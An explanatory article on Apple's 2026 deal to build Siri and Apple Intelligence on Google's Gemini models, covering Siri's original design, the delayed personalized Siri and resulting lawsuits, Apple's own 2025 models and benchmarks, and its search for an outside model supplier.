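# Apple's deal with Google to build Siri and Apple Intelligence on Gemini

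## Siri, Apple Intelligence and Gemini before the deal

On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration on artificial intelligence. Apple would base the next generation of its own AI models, which would help run the iPhone's voice assistant, Siri, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. In the joint statement, which Google (2026) published on its blog, Apple said it chose Google's technology because it "provides the most capable foundation" for Apple's models. This was unusual for Apple, which likes to own the technology its products depend on. It designs its own processors, writes its own operating systems, and had built two generations of AI models in-house. Google is also a competitor, since it makes Android, the iPhone's main rival.

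### How the original Siri worked

Siri started in 2010 as a separate iPhone app. Apple bought the company that made it and built the assistant into the iPhone 4S in October 2011, years before today's kind of large language model existed.

Siri handled a spoken request in stages. A small detector listened for "Hey Siri", and speech recognition turned the speech that followed into text. Language-processing software then matched the text to one of a fixed set of tasks, which Apple calls intents, and picked out the details the task needed. Finally, Siri or an app carried out the task.

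The sorting stage could handle some variety in wording. In an example from Holloway's *Voice Assistants (Siri)*, "Send Jane $20 with Square Cash" and "Shoot 20 bucks to my wife" both become the same payment request. The system was rigid because it could sort sentences into only a few kinds of request.

Apple first let outside apps into Siri in 2016 through a toolkit named SiriKit. The toolkit groups intents, or types of request, into domains such as messaging or workouts. According to Apple's *System intents*, the fitness domain consists of starting, pausing, resuming, ending and cancelling a workout, and the calling domain consists of placing a call. An app registers for the intents it can serve. Siri does the voice and language recognition, according to Apple's *Siri for Developers*, so the app receives something closer to a filled-in form than a sentence.

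The app and the assistant then go through three phases, which Apple's *Siri* describes for designers. In the "resolve" phase, the app checks that it has every detail it needs. If the user asks to message Amy and the address book holds several Amys, the app has Siri ask which one. In the "confirm" phase, the user can approve the action (Apple requires this where money is involved), and the app can flag a problem, such as the pickup shop for an order being closed. In the "handle" phase, the app carries out the action and returns a result, such as a receipt.

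SiriKit worked well for tasks Apple's engineers had foreseen, such as messaging Amy, but much less well for anything else. Smashing Magazine's *Will SiriKit’s Intents Fit Your App?* (2018) complained that developers couldn't use it if their apps fell outside the listed intents. Apple loosened the rule later that year with shortcuts, which let developers define custom intents for jobs like ordering a meal. But Siri did no real language processing on these, so users had to make up a phrase and then say it exactly. Saying "get me a coffee" would not trigger a shortcut saved as "Order coffee".

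Lengthening the list was slow work, too. Siri answered questions by searching a colossal list of keywords in several languages, and some new features forced engineers to rebuild its database from scratch, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. John Burkey, a former Apple engineer, told The New York Times in 2023 that updating the database with new capabilities took weeks. (Burkey left Apple in 2016 after less than two years there, so this is testimony about the Siri of the mid-2010s. Apple declined to comment on Siri for the article, which Firstpost's *AI race how Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant lost to ChatGPT* reprinted.)

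### What a large language model does differently

The Times reporters called Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant "command-and-control systems", meaning that they can respond to a finite list of requests and otherwise say they can't help. The reporters contrasted them with chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which run on large language models.

A large language model processes text as short pieces called tokens. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. To predict text well across an enormous and varied collection of writing, the model has to learn a good deal about grammar, facts, how people ask for things, and what a useful reply looks like. So it can respond sensibly to a sentence that no engineer planned for, without matching it to a list of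 permitted requests.

No single intent covers a request like "Find the restaurant my sister mentioned and tell me if I can get there before my six o'clock call". A language model can split it into steps: search the messages, look up the address, check the calendar and estimate the travel time.

A language model can't carry out those steps by itself because it only produces output such as text. It has to write a structured command, which other software then runs. Assistants built on language models therefore still partly rely on lists of supported actions. A June 2026 reply in Apple Developer Forums' *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence* explains that the rebuilt Siri understands natural language without memorized phrases, but that its new abilities still depend on actions that apps declare in a set format. The model takes over the job of matching a person's words to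 those actions.

Language models also fail differently from the old Siri, which mostly gave up when a request wasn't on its list. A language model will usually respond anyway, and its response may be fluent and wrong. That is a nuisance in a chatbot, but it could do real damage in an assistant that can send messages and move money.

How much Siri's old design explains Apple's later trouble is debatable. MacStories' *The New York Times Declares that Voice Assistants Have Lost* called it "a bit facile" to name a winner based on where the voice assistants had started, because Apple was already researching language models. That was fair, since Apple did go on to build such models despite Siri's command-and-control design, but it still ended up turning to Google.

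### Size, training and where a model runs

A *foundation model* is a large AI model, trained on a broad range of data, that a company can use to build many different features. The same model might summarize an email, rewrite a paragraph and interpret a request to Siri, sometimes with a small add-on tuned for each task.

A model's *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside it. Their count is a rough measure of the model's size and, less reliably, of its ability. *Training* sets those numbers. Apple says it trained its June 2026 models in what is now the standard order: pre-training on a large amount of data, then supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts it toward answers that score well. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer a request. A company pays for training up front and for inference each time a user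 asks a question.

A phone's memory limits how many parameters a model running on it can have. A model with 3 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, a common format, needs 6 gigabytes of working memory, which is most or all of what many phones have. Engineers can reduce this by storing each number less precisely (quantization). At half a byte each, the same model fits in 1.5 gigabytes, but a model with a trillion parameters would still need 500 gigabytes, far more than any phone has.

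Devices are limited in computation as well as memory, and a model's design affects how much computation it needs. A *dense* model uses all its parameters for every token, which takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. A *sparse* model uses only some of them. The best-known kind is the mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into blocks called experts and uses a small routing component to choose a few for each input. Apple's 2026 family has one on-device model of each type: a dense one with 3 billion parameters, and a sparse one with 20 billion that activates between 1 and 4 billion at a time. At two operations per parameter, the dense model needs about 6 billion operations per token and the sparse one between 2 and 8 billion, while a dense model with 20 billion parameters would need about 40 billion.

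Sparsity doesn't normally save memory, because the router may select any expert at any moment, so all of them have to stay in fast working memory. Apple says this is what has limited such models on consumer hardware. It therefore kept the full model in the device's slower flash storage and loaded only the experts each request needed, a design that *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes as a variation on the mixture of experts.

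Developers can also improve a small model by training it on the outputs of a stronger one. This is called *distillation*, and the strong model is the teacher and the small one the student. If a training text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", it supplies only one word to follow "is". A teacher gives every candidate word a probability, which is very high for Canberra, low but not negligible for Sydney, and close to zero for "purple". Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, so the student learns more from each example than it would from the text alone. If the developer has only the teacher's finished answers, it can train the student on those as text, which provides less information but often works well. The student usually remains weaker than its teacher, but it can be considerably better than a model of the same size trained without one.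 A company that has to fit its models into phones therefore has a strong reason to want access to a very strong teacher.

Some requests are too hard for any model that fits on a phone. An on-device model works without a network connection and the user's data can stay on the phone, but memory, heat and battery limit how capable the model can be. A server can hold a far larger model, but somebody else's computer then has to process what may be very private material. Either option can be faster, because the phone avoids the network delay, while data-center chips can run large models faster than any phone could.

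### Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features built into its operating systems. Apple announced them in June 2024 and began releasing them that October. They included tools for proofreading and rewriting text, notification summaries, image generation, and a way to remove unwanted objects from photos. Apple also promised a Siri that could draw on the user's personal information, but didn't deliver it on time.

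The features are free but require an iPhone 15 Pro or later, an iPad or Mac with an Apple M-series chip, or one of a few other recent models. Apple said the AI processors in older chips weren't powerful enough. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo attributed the cutoff to memory, which fits the arithmetic above.

The features ran on the Apple Foundation Models, a small one on the device and a larger one on servers. The server model ran on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing AI requests without keeping the data or exposing it to staff. Apple introduced a second generation in June 2025 and let outside developers use the on-device model in their apps. Apple built both generations itself. For some harder requests, Siri could pass the question to ChatGPT with the user's permission, so Apple already used an outside model before it turned to Google, but only as an optional extra.

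### Gemini the models and Gemini the app

Google uses the name Gemini for two things, and coverage of the deal often runs them together.

Google's research arm, Google DeepMind, announced the Gemini family of large language models in December 2023. The models are multimodal: they handle images, audio and video as well as text. The first generation came in three sizes: Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for general use, and Nano, small enough to run on a phone. Google put Nano into its Pixel 8 Pro, and in January 2024 it agreed with Samsung to build Nano and Pro into the Galaxy S24 phones, so Apple would not be the first rival phone maker to use Gemini. When the Apple deal was announced, the leading version was Gemini 3 Pro, a sparse mixture-of-experts model from November 2025. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4.

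The Gemini *app* is a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT. Google launched it as Bard in March 2023, running on older models, and renamed it Gemini in February 2024. It runs on the Gemini models, roughly as ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT models. iPhone users could already chat with it well before January 2026, without using Siri. The joint statement covers the models and Google's cloud technology but doesn't mention the app.

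### The search payments

Apple and Google already had a very large business arrangement, in which Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, Apple's web browser. Unless a user has changed the settings, queries typed into Safari's address bar go to Google, which can sell advertising alongside the results.

The size of the payment was secret for years, as both companies wanted, until it came out in the US Justice Department's antitrust case over Google's dominance of search. Google paid Apple $20 billion for the default position in 2022, according to court documents reported in Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Payments to Apple Reached $20 Billion in 2022, Cue Says* (2024; Eddy Cue is Apple's head of services). The trial judge found that Google had monopolized search but let it keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple. In July 2026, antitrust enforcers were asking an appeals court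 to reverse the decision on revenue sharing, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

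## The Siri promised in 2024 and why it was delayed

Apple first tried to fix Siri's rigidity with its own models. On June 10, 2024, at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), where it previews each year's software, the company showed a "more personal" Siri with three new abilities: personal context, onscreen awareness and in-app actions.

*Personal context* would let Siri search the user's messages, emails, calendar, photos and files for answers. *Onscreen awareness* would let it use what was on the display, so someone who had just received a friend's new address by text could say "Add this address to his contact card". *In-app actions* would let Siri perform hundreds of operations inside apps, by Apple's count, and combine them, for example by finding a photo, brightening it and putting it in a note. Apple planned to deliver all this as part of iOS 18, according to MacRumors' *Apple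 Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026). iOS 18 first came out in September 2024, and the new Siri was to follow in an update within a year of the announcement.

### What one demonstration required of the software

In the best-known demonstration, an Apple presenter played a woman about to meet her mother at the airport. She asked Siri when her mom's flight would land, then what their lunch plan was, then how long it would take to get there from the airport. She never named an airline, a restaurant or an app. To answer her, the software would have to:

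1. work out which contact is "my mom";
2. search the user's email for the flight, and pick this trip over last year's;
3. read off the flight number and check it with a live tracking service, since the email gives only the scheduled time;
4. find the lunch plan in a conversation in Messages, where the two of them may have changed their minds twice;
5. match the restaurant to a place on the map, and calculate the route from the airport instead of from wherever the phone is.

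The old Siri could already do some of this, such as giving directions to a named place. Finding the flight and the lunch plan is harder because the software has to interpret ordinary writing that wasn't meant for Siri.

The steps also depend on each other, so all five have to work. If each works 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole chain works only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For the chain to work 95% of the time, each step has to work about 99% of the time. The user may also not notice a failure right away. If the software picks the wrong email, it will give the arrival time of the wrong flight, and the user may find out only at the airport.

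### The advertising and the delay

Apple began advertising the new Siri in commercials and videos in September 2024, when the iPhone 16 went on sale, long before it had a version it could release. In one ad, the actor Bella Ramsey sees an acquaintance whose name Ramsey has forgotten and asks Siri for the name of the man from a meeting at a café a couple of months earlier. Siri answers in time for Ramsey to greet him by name. The version of Apple Intelligence released that October could proofread an email but could not answer a request like Ramsey's.

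On March 7, 2025, Apple said the features would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them "in the coming year". It withdrew the ads, which had been running for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026). The next month the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Apple change or drop several of its claims about Apple Intelligence, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026). One problem was the phrase "available now", which the division took to imply that the updated Siri was available too.

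Apple conceded at WWDC in June 2025 that the new Siri still wasn't ready, according to the Associated Press's *Apple admits it's not ready to roll out Siri AI* (Liedtke, 2025). Its executives gave 2026 as the target. Apple had planned to add some of the features in March 2026, with iOS 26.4. In February, the press reported that they would probably slip to May and September, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Claims It Misled Investors*. The rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, came out with iOS 27 in September 2026, 27 months after Apple first showed the features.

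### The false-advertising suits

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in California on March 19, 2025, twelve days after the company announced the delay. The complaint that combined his case with seven related ones named 69 plaintiffs, who argued that they had bought phones, or paid too much for them, because of a feature that didn't exist. *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (Clarkson, Hart, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective buyers wanted an upgraded Siri more than any other Apple Intelligence feature.

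Apple replied that its marketing wasn't misleading, because it had already delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had said from the start that features would arrive over time. This is a fair defence of the Apple Intelligence brand as a whole, but a weaker one of a commercial that shows one particular feature at work. The two sides reached a provisional settlement in December 2025, before the court ruled on Apple's motion to dismiss the case, so it's hard to know whether the defence would have succeeded.

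Under the settlement, signed in May 2026, Apple pays $250 million. US buyers of an iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max, or of any iPhone 16 model, can claim if they bought it between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025. They must state that they expected one of the new Siri features and didn't get it. The presumptive payment is $25 per phone, but it can drop below that or rise to as much as $95 depending on how many people claim. Tsai (2026) remarked in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* that $25 isn't much consolation to someone who paid over $800 for a phone because of its advertised features.

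Claimants will probably get more than that. In November 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated at least $61 per iPhone if claims didn't jump sharply, according to Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*. If the lawyers receive the full $70 million in fees that the agreement lets them request, about $174 million will be left for claimants after other costs. At $61 each, that covers about 2.8 million phones, or about 8% of the 37 million eligible. The plaintiffs' experts had estimated total damages at about $2.26 billion, which is also $61 per phone. So an owner who files may recover roughly the whole alleged overpayment, while Apple pays about 11% of the total, because most owners won't file.

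Judge Noël Wise provisionally approved the settlement in July 2026. Five of the plaintiffs had objected that it didn't distinguish between stronger and weaker claims, but Wise disagreed, reasoning that the missing features were worth the same on every eligible phone. The *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is not a finding that Apple did anything wrong. The deadline for claims is December 21, 2026. Wise has set the final hearing for February 24, 2027, and payments will start several months after that, MacRumors (2026) reported.

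Apple's shareholders have sued separately, and the settlement leaves their cases open. Eric Tucker filed the first in June 2025, according to MacTech (2026). A Florida police pension fund filed another in July. The shareholders argue that Apple misled them about how far along the new Siri was and that the share price fell when the truth came out. Apple asked the court to dismiss their class action in February 2026, and both sides have since finished their written arguments, according to Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents investors.

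### Apple's two explanations

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, gave the first detailed account of the failure in interviews after WWDC 2025. According to Chang and Chen's summary of those interviews in *Apple pushes Siri overhaul to 2026 after initial AI Framework rebuild*, the first version of the new Siri had fallen short of Apple's quality standards, and the company was rebuilding the assistant on a more advanced architecture. Federighi called the two designs V1 and V2. He said that V1 was working around the time of the June 2024 announcement and that Apple was confident it could ship it by December or, failing that, by spring. Engineers spent months improving V1, but by the spring of 2025 they had concluded that further work would not make it good enough.

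Bloomberg reported that Federighi told employees more at a meeting in August 2025. V1 was a hybrid in which the old Siri software still handled familiar commands, such as setting timers, and a new system based on large language models handled the rest. Apple couldn't get the combination up to its standard, so V2 would use one new system for everything.

Apple probably kept the old software out of caution, since it already set timers reliably for hundreds of millions of people. But a hybrid has to route each request to one system before either has fully interpreted it. If a user says "Set a timer for when my mom lands", the old system can set the timer, but only the new one can find the flight. If the user then adds "make it ten minutes earlier", whichever system receives the request needs a record of what the other just did. Apple hasn't published V1's errors, so this example only illustrates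 the kind of problem such a design can cause.

Robby Walker, who then ran the Siri team day to day, told his staff in March 2025 that the new features worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time, according to Bloomberg's report of the meeting. That would be enough for an impressive demonstration, but it would frustrate users. A task with five steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, would succeed about as often.

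Mike Rockwell, who had since taken over Siri, gave a different account after WWDC in June 2026. He said that in 2025 Apple had built a first version that was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri", with tool calling added so that a language model could issue commands to other software. The team "had it working", but felt it didn't deliver the experience they wanted. They also had a more ambitious design, so they chose that and rebuilt Siri from the ground up. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* has his full remarks.

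The executives agree that Apple first built on top of the old Siri, then gave that up and started again, but they give different reasons. Federighi described software that wasn't good enough to release, while Rockwell described software that worked but wasn't ambitious enough. Rockwell's account is more flattering to Apple, and he gave it when the company had a new product to promote. Federighi's fits better with the reliability figures that Walker reportedly gave. It also explains why Apple accepted public embarrassment and pulled its commercials, which would be odd if the upgrade worked. Both accounts could be true if Rockwell meant that the software worked most of the time.

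The dates don't quite match either. Federighi's V1 existed in 2024, and Apple abandoned it in the spring of 2025. Rockwell, who took charge of Siri only that March, placed his first version in 2025. He may have meant V1 in its last months, or a later attempt that the public never saw. Apple was still planning to release some of the features in March 2026, which slightly supports the second reading. The Siri released in September 2026 runs on models that Apple built with Google, so it can't be exactly what Federighi's engineers were building in June 2025. At some point the underlying models changed as well as the architecture.

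TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* questions whether Rockwell's explanation is satisfying, since a company with Apple's talent and experience could have known from the start what a true AI assistant would need. This criticism has some merit, because ChatGPT had been public for a year and a half when Apple announced the new Siri, and rivals were already trying to build assistants around language models. But nobody had yet released an assistant that could reliably act across a person's private data and apps, so Apple had no finished product to copy.

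### The dispute over the demonstration

Accounts also differ on how much of the new Siri existed in June 2024. The Information reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that members of the Siri team had never seen working versions of some of the demonstrated features, including the search for the mother's flight. By this account, the only new feature running on test devices was the ribbon of colored light around the edge of the screen. A month earlier, John Gruber, a prominent writer on Apple, had pointed out that Apple hadn't let any outsider try the features or even see them run live.

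Apple's executives rejected this. Federighi told The Wall Street Journal in June 2025 that Apple had filmed real, working software with a real language model behind it. The Information's sources were anonymous, and some may have held grudges. But Federighi also had a motive to deny their account, since Apple was already facing lawsuits over this point. Both accounts could be true if a small group had a prototype that ran well enough to film and much of the Siri team never saw it. In that case, the demonstration was genuine but gave little indication of when users would get the features.

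Better evidence exists but isn't public. During the false-advertising case, Apple gave the plaintiffs sworn written answers about the development and timing of the new Siri, along with tens of thousands of pages of technical, marketing and internal documents, according to Clarkson and colleagues. The case settled, so this material won't come out at trial there, but it might in the shareholder suits if they go ahead. Tucker's complaint alleges that Apple had no functional prototype.

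Former employees also described a quarrel between Apple's AI and software groups. John Giannandrea, whom Apple had hired from Google in 2018, ran the AI group, which was responsible for Siri. Federighi ran the much larger software group, which makes the operating systems and had begun to hire its own AI engineers. According to The Information, people in the software group thought the AI group was slow and content with small improvements, and resented its higher pay and faster promotions. Apple also kept changing its plan for the models. It first meant to build a small one for the phone and a large one for its servers, then considered a single large server model, then changed the plan again. It's hard to say how much these problems contributed to the delay, but the personalized Siri needed both groups because a language model can't act inside apps unless the operating system lets it.

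About a decade ago, Dan Riccio, then Apple's head of hardware, warned colleagues that AI might one day threaten the company's devices, and had Rockwell draw up a five-year plan for a new Siri. Apple's leadership wasn't interested, according to PhoneArena.

### New leadership and departures

In March 2025 Apple moved Siri from Giannandrea to Rockwell, who had led the development of the Vision Pro headset. Rockwell reported to Federighi, so one executive now oversaw both Siri and the operating systems. Giannandrea kept AI research. In April Rockwell began demoting or replacing Siri's managers and brought in people from the Vision Pro software group, according to *Siri Management Team Gets Overhaul After Apple Intelligence Failure* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. He also reorganized the teams responsible for speech, understanding, performance and user experience.

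Apple then began to lose the people who built its models. Ruoming Pang, who ran the foundation models team, left for Meta in July 2025, reportedly for a pay package of more than $200 million. Tom Gunter, Mark Lee and Bowen Zhang, senior researchers on the team, followed within weeks. Walker left Apple that autumn. So did Ke Yang, who went to Meta just after taking over a project to let Siri answer questions from the web. These departures made it harder for Apple to catch up using its own models, but they can't have caused the original delay, which Apple had announced months earlier.

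On December 1, 2025, Apple announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire in the spring of 2026. It hired Amar Subramanya as vice president of AI, also under Federighi, to run the foundation models, machine learning research and AI safety. Subramanya had been at Microsoft for only a few months. Before that he spent 16 years at Google, where he led engineering for the Gemini app. Apple announced its agreement with Google six weeks after hiring him.

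### Apple's own models of 2025

The personalized Siri needed a capable model as well as a good architecture. The best public evidence on Apple's models in this period is *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, the company's July 2025 technical report on the second generation of models behind Apple Intelligence. These models were newer than any that V1 could have used when Apple promised the personalized Siri.

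The on-device model had about 3 billion parameters. To fit it into a phone, Apple stored most parameters in 2 bits each instead of the usual 16, which cut its size from 6 gigabytes to about 0.75. Two bits can distinguish only four values, and rounding a finished model's parameters that coarsely would ruin it, so Apple simulated the rounding during training and the model learned to work with coarse numbers. The engineers found that training went more smoothly with the balanced values −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 than with −2, −1, 0 and 1 (the software multiplies these by a scaling factor). They then added small trainable components, called adapters, to recover some of the lost quality.

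Apple also used distillation, with its own teacher model. It trained the small model on about 14 trillion tokens, then expanded a copy into a mixture of experts with 64 experts. That larger model became the teacher for the last tenth of the small model's training. This cut the cost of producing a teacher by 90%, but the small model learned from an enlarged version of itself rather than from one of the world's strongest models.

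The server model used a design that Apple calls a parallel-track mixture of experts. A large model is usually too big for one chip, so engineers split each of its layers across several. The chips then have to stop and exchange results about twice per layer, which slows the model. Apple divided the model into several smaller ones, called "tracks", which run side by side and exchange results only after each block of layers. With blocks of four layers, a 40-layer model would need 10 exchanges instead of 80. Within the tracks, every second layer was a mixture of experts.

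Apple compressed this model too, to about 3.6 bits per parameter, with a method originally designed for images in video games. Its graphics processors already contain circuits that unpack this format, so decompression took almost no extra computation. These techniques suited Apple's aim of running AI cheaply on chips of its own design. But Apple trained the server model on 8,192 AI chips from Google's cloud service, so it already depended on Google for part of its AI work well before the Gemini agreement.

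The report compares both models with outside ones on three tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. MMMLU is the same test translated into other languages, and MGSM is a set of school-level math problems in several languages. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MMLU | MMMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small models** | | | |
| Apple on-device | 67.9 | 60.6 | 74.9 |
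| Qwen-2.5-3B (Alibaba) | 66.4 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B (Alibaba) | 75.1 | 66.5 | 83.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B (Google) | 62.8 | 56.7 | 74.7 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B (Google) | 57.8 | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| **Large models** | | | |
| Apple server | 80.2 | 74.6 | 87.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 84.9 | 80.2 | 90.3 |
| Qwen-3-235B (Alibaba) | 87.5 | 83.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.0 | 90.3 |

Apple's small model did well for its size. It beat Qwen-2.5-3B on all three tests and narrowly beat Gemma-3-4B on math, though the somewhat larger Qwen-3-4B was clearly ahead. Apple also writes that its model beat Gemma-3n-E4B on math, but its own table shows the model almost three points behind. These scores are for the model before compression. The 2-bit version that ran on phones scored 64.4% on MMLU, about three and a half points lower. The rival models would presumably also score lower if compressed as much.

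The server model came last in its group on every test. On MMLU it got about 20% of questions wrong, compared with 14% for GPT-4o and 12% or 13% for Qwen-3-235B. Human graders who compared answers side by side preferred it to Llama 4 Scout, the outside model closest to it in size, despite its lower test scores. But they ranked it behind Qwen-3-235B and GPT-4o, and on questions about images they preferred both Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o to it.

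The gap between Apple's models and the best ones was wider than the table suggests. Apple left out the leading models of mid-2025, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It also turned off any such feature in the outside models it tested. In July 2025, Apple's strongest model was behind GPT-4o, which was 14 months old. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, a month before Apple promised the personalized Siri. Apple's customers could see some of the difference, because the ChatGPT option in Siri had launched with GPT-4o.

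None of these tests measures what the personalized Siri had to do. A model can score lower than GPT-4o on law and physics questions and still pick the right email, and Apple trained its models to use tools, with human annotators correcting them step by step on realistic tasks. Neither Federighi nor Rockwell blamed the models for the delay. Still, a weaker model tends to make more mistakes at each step, and those mistakes compound over a five-step request. By the time the report came out, Apple was talking to outside companies about using their models instead.

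## Apple's search for an outside model in 2025

Apple started testing other companies' models for Siri in the spring of 2025, after a shake-up put Mike Rockwell in charge of the assistant. Early that year, executives met to decide what to recommend to chief executive Tim Cook about Siri, and Rockwell volunteered to fix it. He expected to replace John Giannandrea as head of AI. But Craig Federighi successfully argued that Rockwell should run only Siri and report to Federighi, according to 9to5Mac's *New report details Apple’s AI shakeup*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman.

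After taking the job, Rockwell told his group to find out whether Siri handled requests better with Apple's own models or with outside ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude. After several rounds of tests, he and other executives concluded that Claude was the most promising. Adrian Perica, Apple's head of corporate development, then opened talks with Anthropic. Gurman (2025) made this public on June 30 in *Apple Eyes Major Shift to Siri to Revitalize Its AI Efforts*.

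Most of what outsiders know about the negotiations comes from Gurman, whose sources are unnamed. Apple, Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the June article. Gurman's record on this story is good but not perfect. In early November he reported that Apple was paying Google for a custom model, ten weeks before the companies announced their deal. But he didn't expect either company ever to discuss the deal publicly, according to Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025). Apple hasn't published its test results, so it's unclear which requests it used or how far ahead Claude was.

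### What Apple wanted from a supplier

Apple wanted to run an outside model on its own servers, whereas businesses usually send their requests to computers run by the model's developer or a cloud company. It asked Anthropic and OpenAI to train versions of their models that could run on Private Cloud Compute, whose servers used high-end Mac chips. Users' emails and messages would then stay on machines that Apple controlled. Gurman reported that Apple had already tested internally whether this was feasible.

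To meet Apple's request, the supplier would have to put a copy of its most valuable product on another company's servers and adapt it to chips that AI developers don't normally use for their largest models. Memory was also a problem. A model with 1.2 trillion parameters, the size Bloomberg later reported for Google's model, fills 600 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. No Mac that Apple offered in 2025 had more than 512 gigabytes of memory, so Apple would have to split such a model across several machines or compress it further.

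The price also mattered because Apple doesn't charge for Siri, so heavier use brings in no subscription income to cover a rising fee. If 500 million people used the assistant (an illustrative figure, not Apple's), a fee of $1 billion a year would come to $2 per person, and a fee of $12 billion would come to $24. Apple would also have to pay for servers and electricity. According to Gurman's unnamed sources, it had already approved a multibillion-dollar budget for running its own models in the cloud in 2026.

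### Anthropic's price

By June, Apple and Anthropic were far apart on price. Gurman reported that Anthropic wanted a multibillion-dollar annual fee that would rise sharply each year. In September, a Bloomberg article reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2025) put the demand at more than $1.5 billion a year. On a podcast in January 2026, Gurman said Anthropic had wanted several billion dollars a year, with the price doubling annually for the next three years. He said that Anthropic was "holding them over a barrel", according to MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026).

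None of these figures comes from either company, and they don't quite match, since $1.5 billion isn't "several billion". The lower figure may have been the first year's fee, or Anthropic may have changed its demand during the talks. The doubling matters more than the starting price. A fee that began at $1.5 billion and doubled each year would reach $12 billion in the fourth year and total $22.5 billion over the four years. If it began at $3 billion, the total would be $45 billion. Four years at the $1 billion a year that Google reportedly accepted would cost $4 billion if the price stayed flat.

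Gurman also said on the podcast that Apple had been "going to rebuild Siri around Claude". That goes further than his June article, where he reported that Apple was at an early stage of considering outside models and hadn't made a final decision. The plan may have become firmer over the summer.

The talks probably failed over price rather than technology or privacy, since Apple kept using Claude internally. According to Gurman, Claude powers many of Apple's internal tools, and Apple runs custom versions of it on its own servers, so Anthropic was apparently willing to let Apple host its models, at least for employees. But serving every Siri user is a far larger job, and Anthropic hasn't given its side of the negotiation.

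### OpenAI's place in the contest

OpenAI was an obvious alternative, since ChatGPT had been answering some Siri questions since December 2024. Gurman reported that OpenAI had also offered that year to train models for Apple's devices, but Apple wasn't interested. When the talks with Anthropic stalled, Apple considered working with OpenAI or others instead.

There are two accounts of why OpenAI didn't become the supplier. A person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the company had made a "conscious decision" not to be Apple's custom model provider. The person said that OpenAI made this decision in the autumn of 2025 and wanted to concentrate on its own AI device, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI decided against Siri deal*. Bloomberg's account, which The Decoder summarized, puts more weight on Apple's wariness of OpenAI, which was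 hiring away Apple's engineers and developing hardware with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief.

As 9to5Mac pointed out, the Financial Times report leaves open whether Apple ever made OpenAI an offer. The dates suggest that by autumn there may have been little for OpenAI to turn down. In the first week of September, Apple formally agreed to test a Google model, which Google had already delivered. Still, OpenAI's planned device gave both companies a reason not to work together. OpenAI wouldn't want to improve a product it hoped to compete with, and Apple wouldn't want Siri to depend on a company trying to replace the iPhone.

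### Buying a company instead

Perica and Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, also considered buying Perplexity, whose product answers questions by searching the web, and Mistral, a French developer of language models. Apple executives met with Mistral as late as July 2025, and Apple seriously evaluated Perplexity's technology over the summer, according to Bloomberg's September article. Apple also talked briefly with Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, though Gurman didn't specify whether Apple was considering a purchase.

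Apple was interested in Perplexity partly as insurance against losing Google's search payments. If the courts had ended them, Apple could have used Perplexity to build a search engine for Safari, according to PhoneArena's *Apple turns to OpenAI and Anthropic for Siri, considers abandoning in-house models*. On September 2 the judge allowed the payments to continue. Bloomberg reported the next day that Apple was no longer actively weighing a bid for Perplexity and was building a competing search feature into Siri. A takeover might also have come too late for the new Siri, which Apple wanted to release in the spring of 2026, because large acquisitions often take many months.

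### The in-house alternative

During these talks, Apple kept working on a Siri that would need no outside model. By August it was developing two versions of the assistant. The version code-named Linwood ran on Apple's models and the one code-named Glenwood ran on outside technology, according to the Bloomberg report quoted by Siegler in *Apple's Great AI Bake Off*. Tuoi Tre News' *Apple in talks to use Google's Gemini AI to power revamped Siri* (2025) reported that Apple was still weeks from choosing between them.

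Federighi told employees that summer that the rebuilding of Siri had "given us the results we needed" and would allow a bigger upgrade than Apple had first announced. Apple had not yet picked a model, but he could say this because much of an assistant is ordinary software, such as the code that searches the phone or opens an app, and Apple needed that software whichever model it chose.

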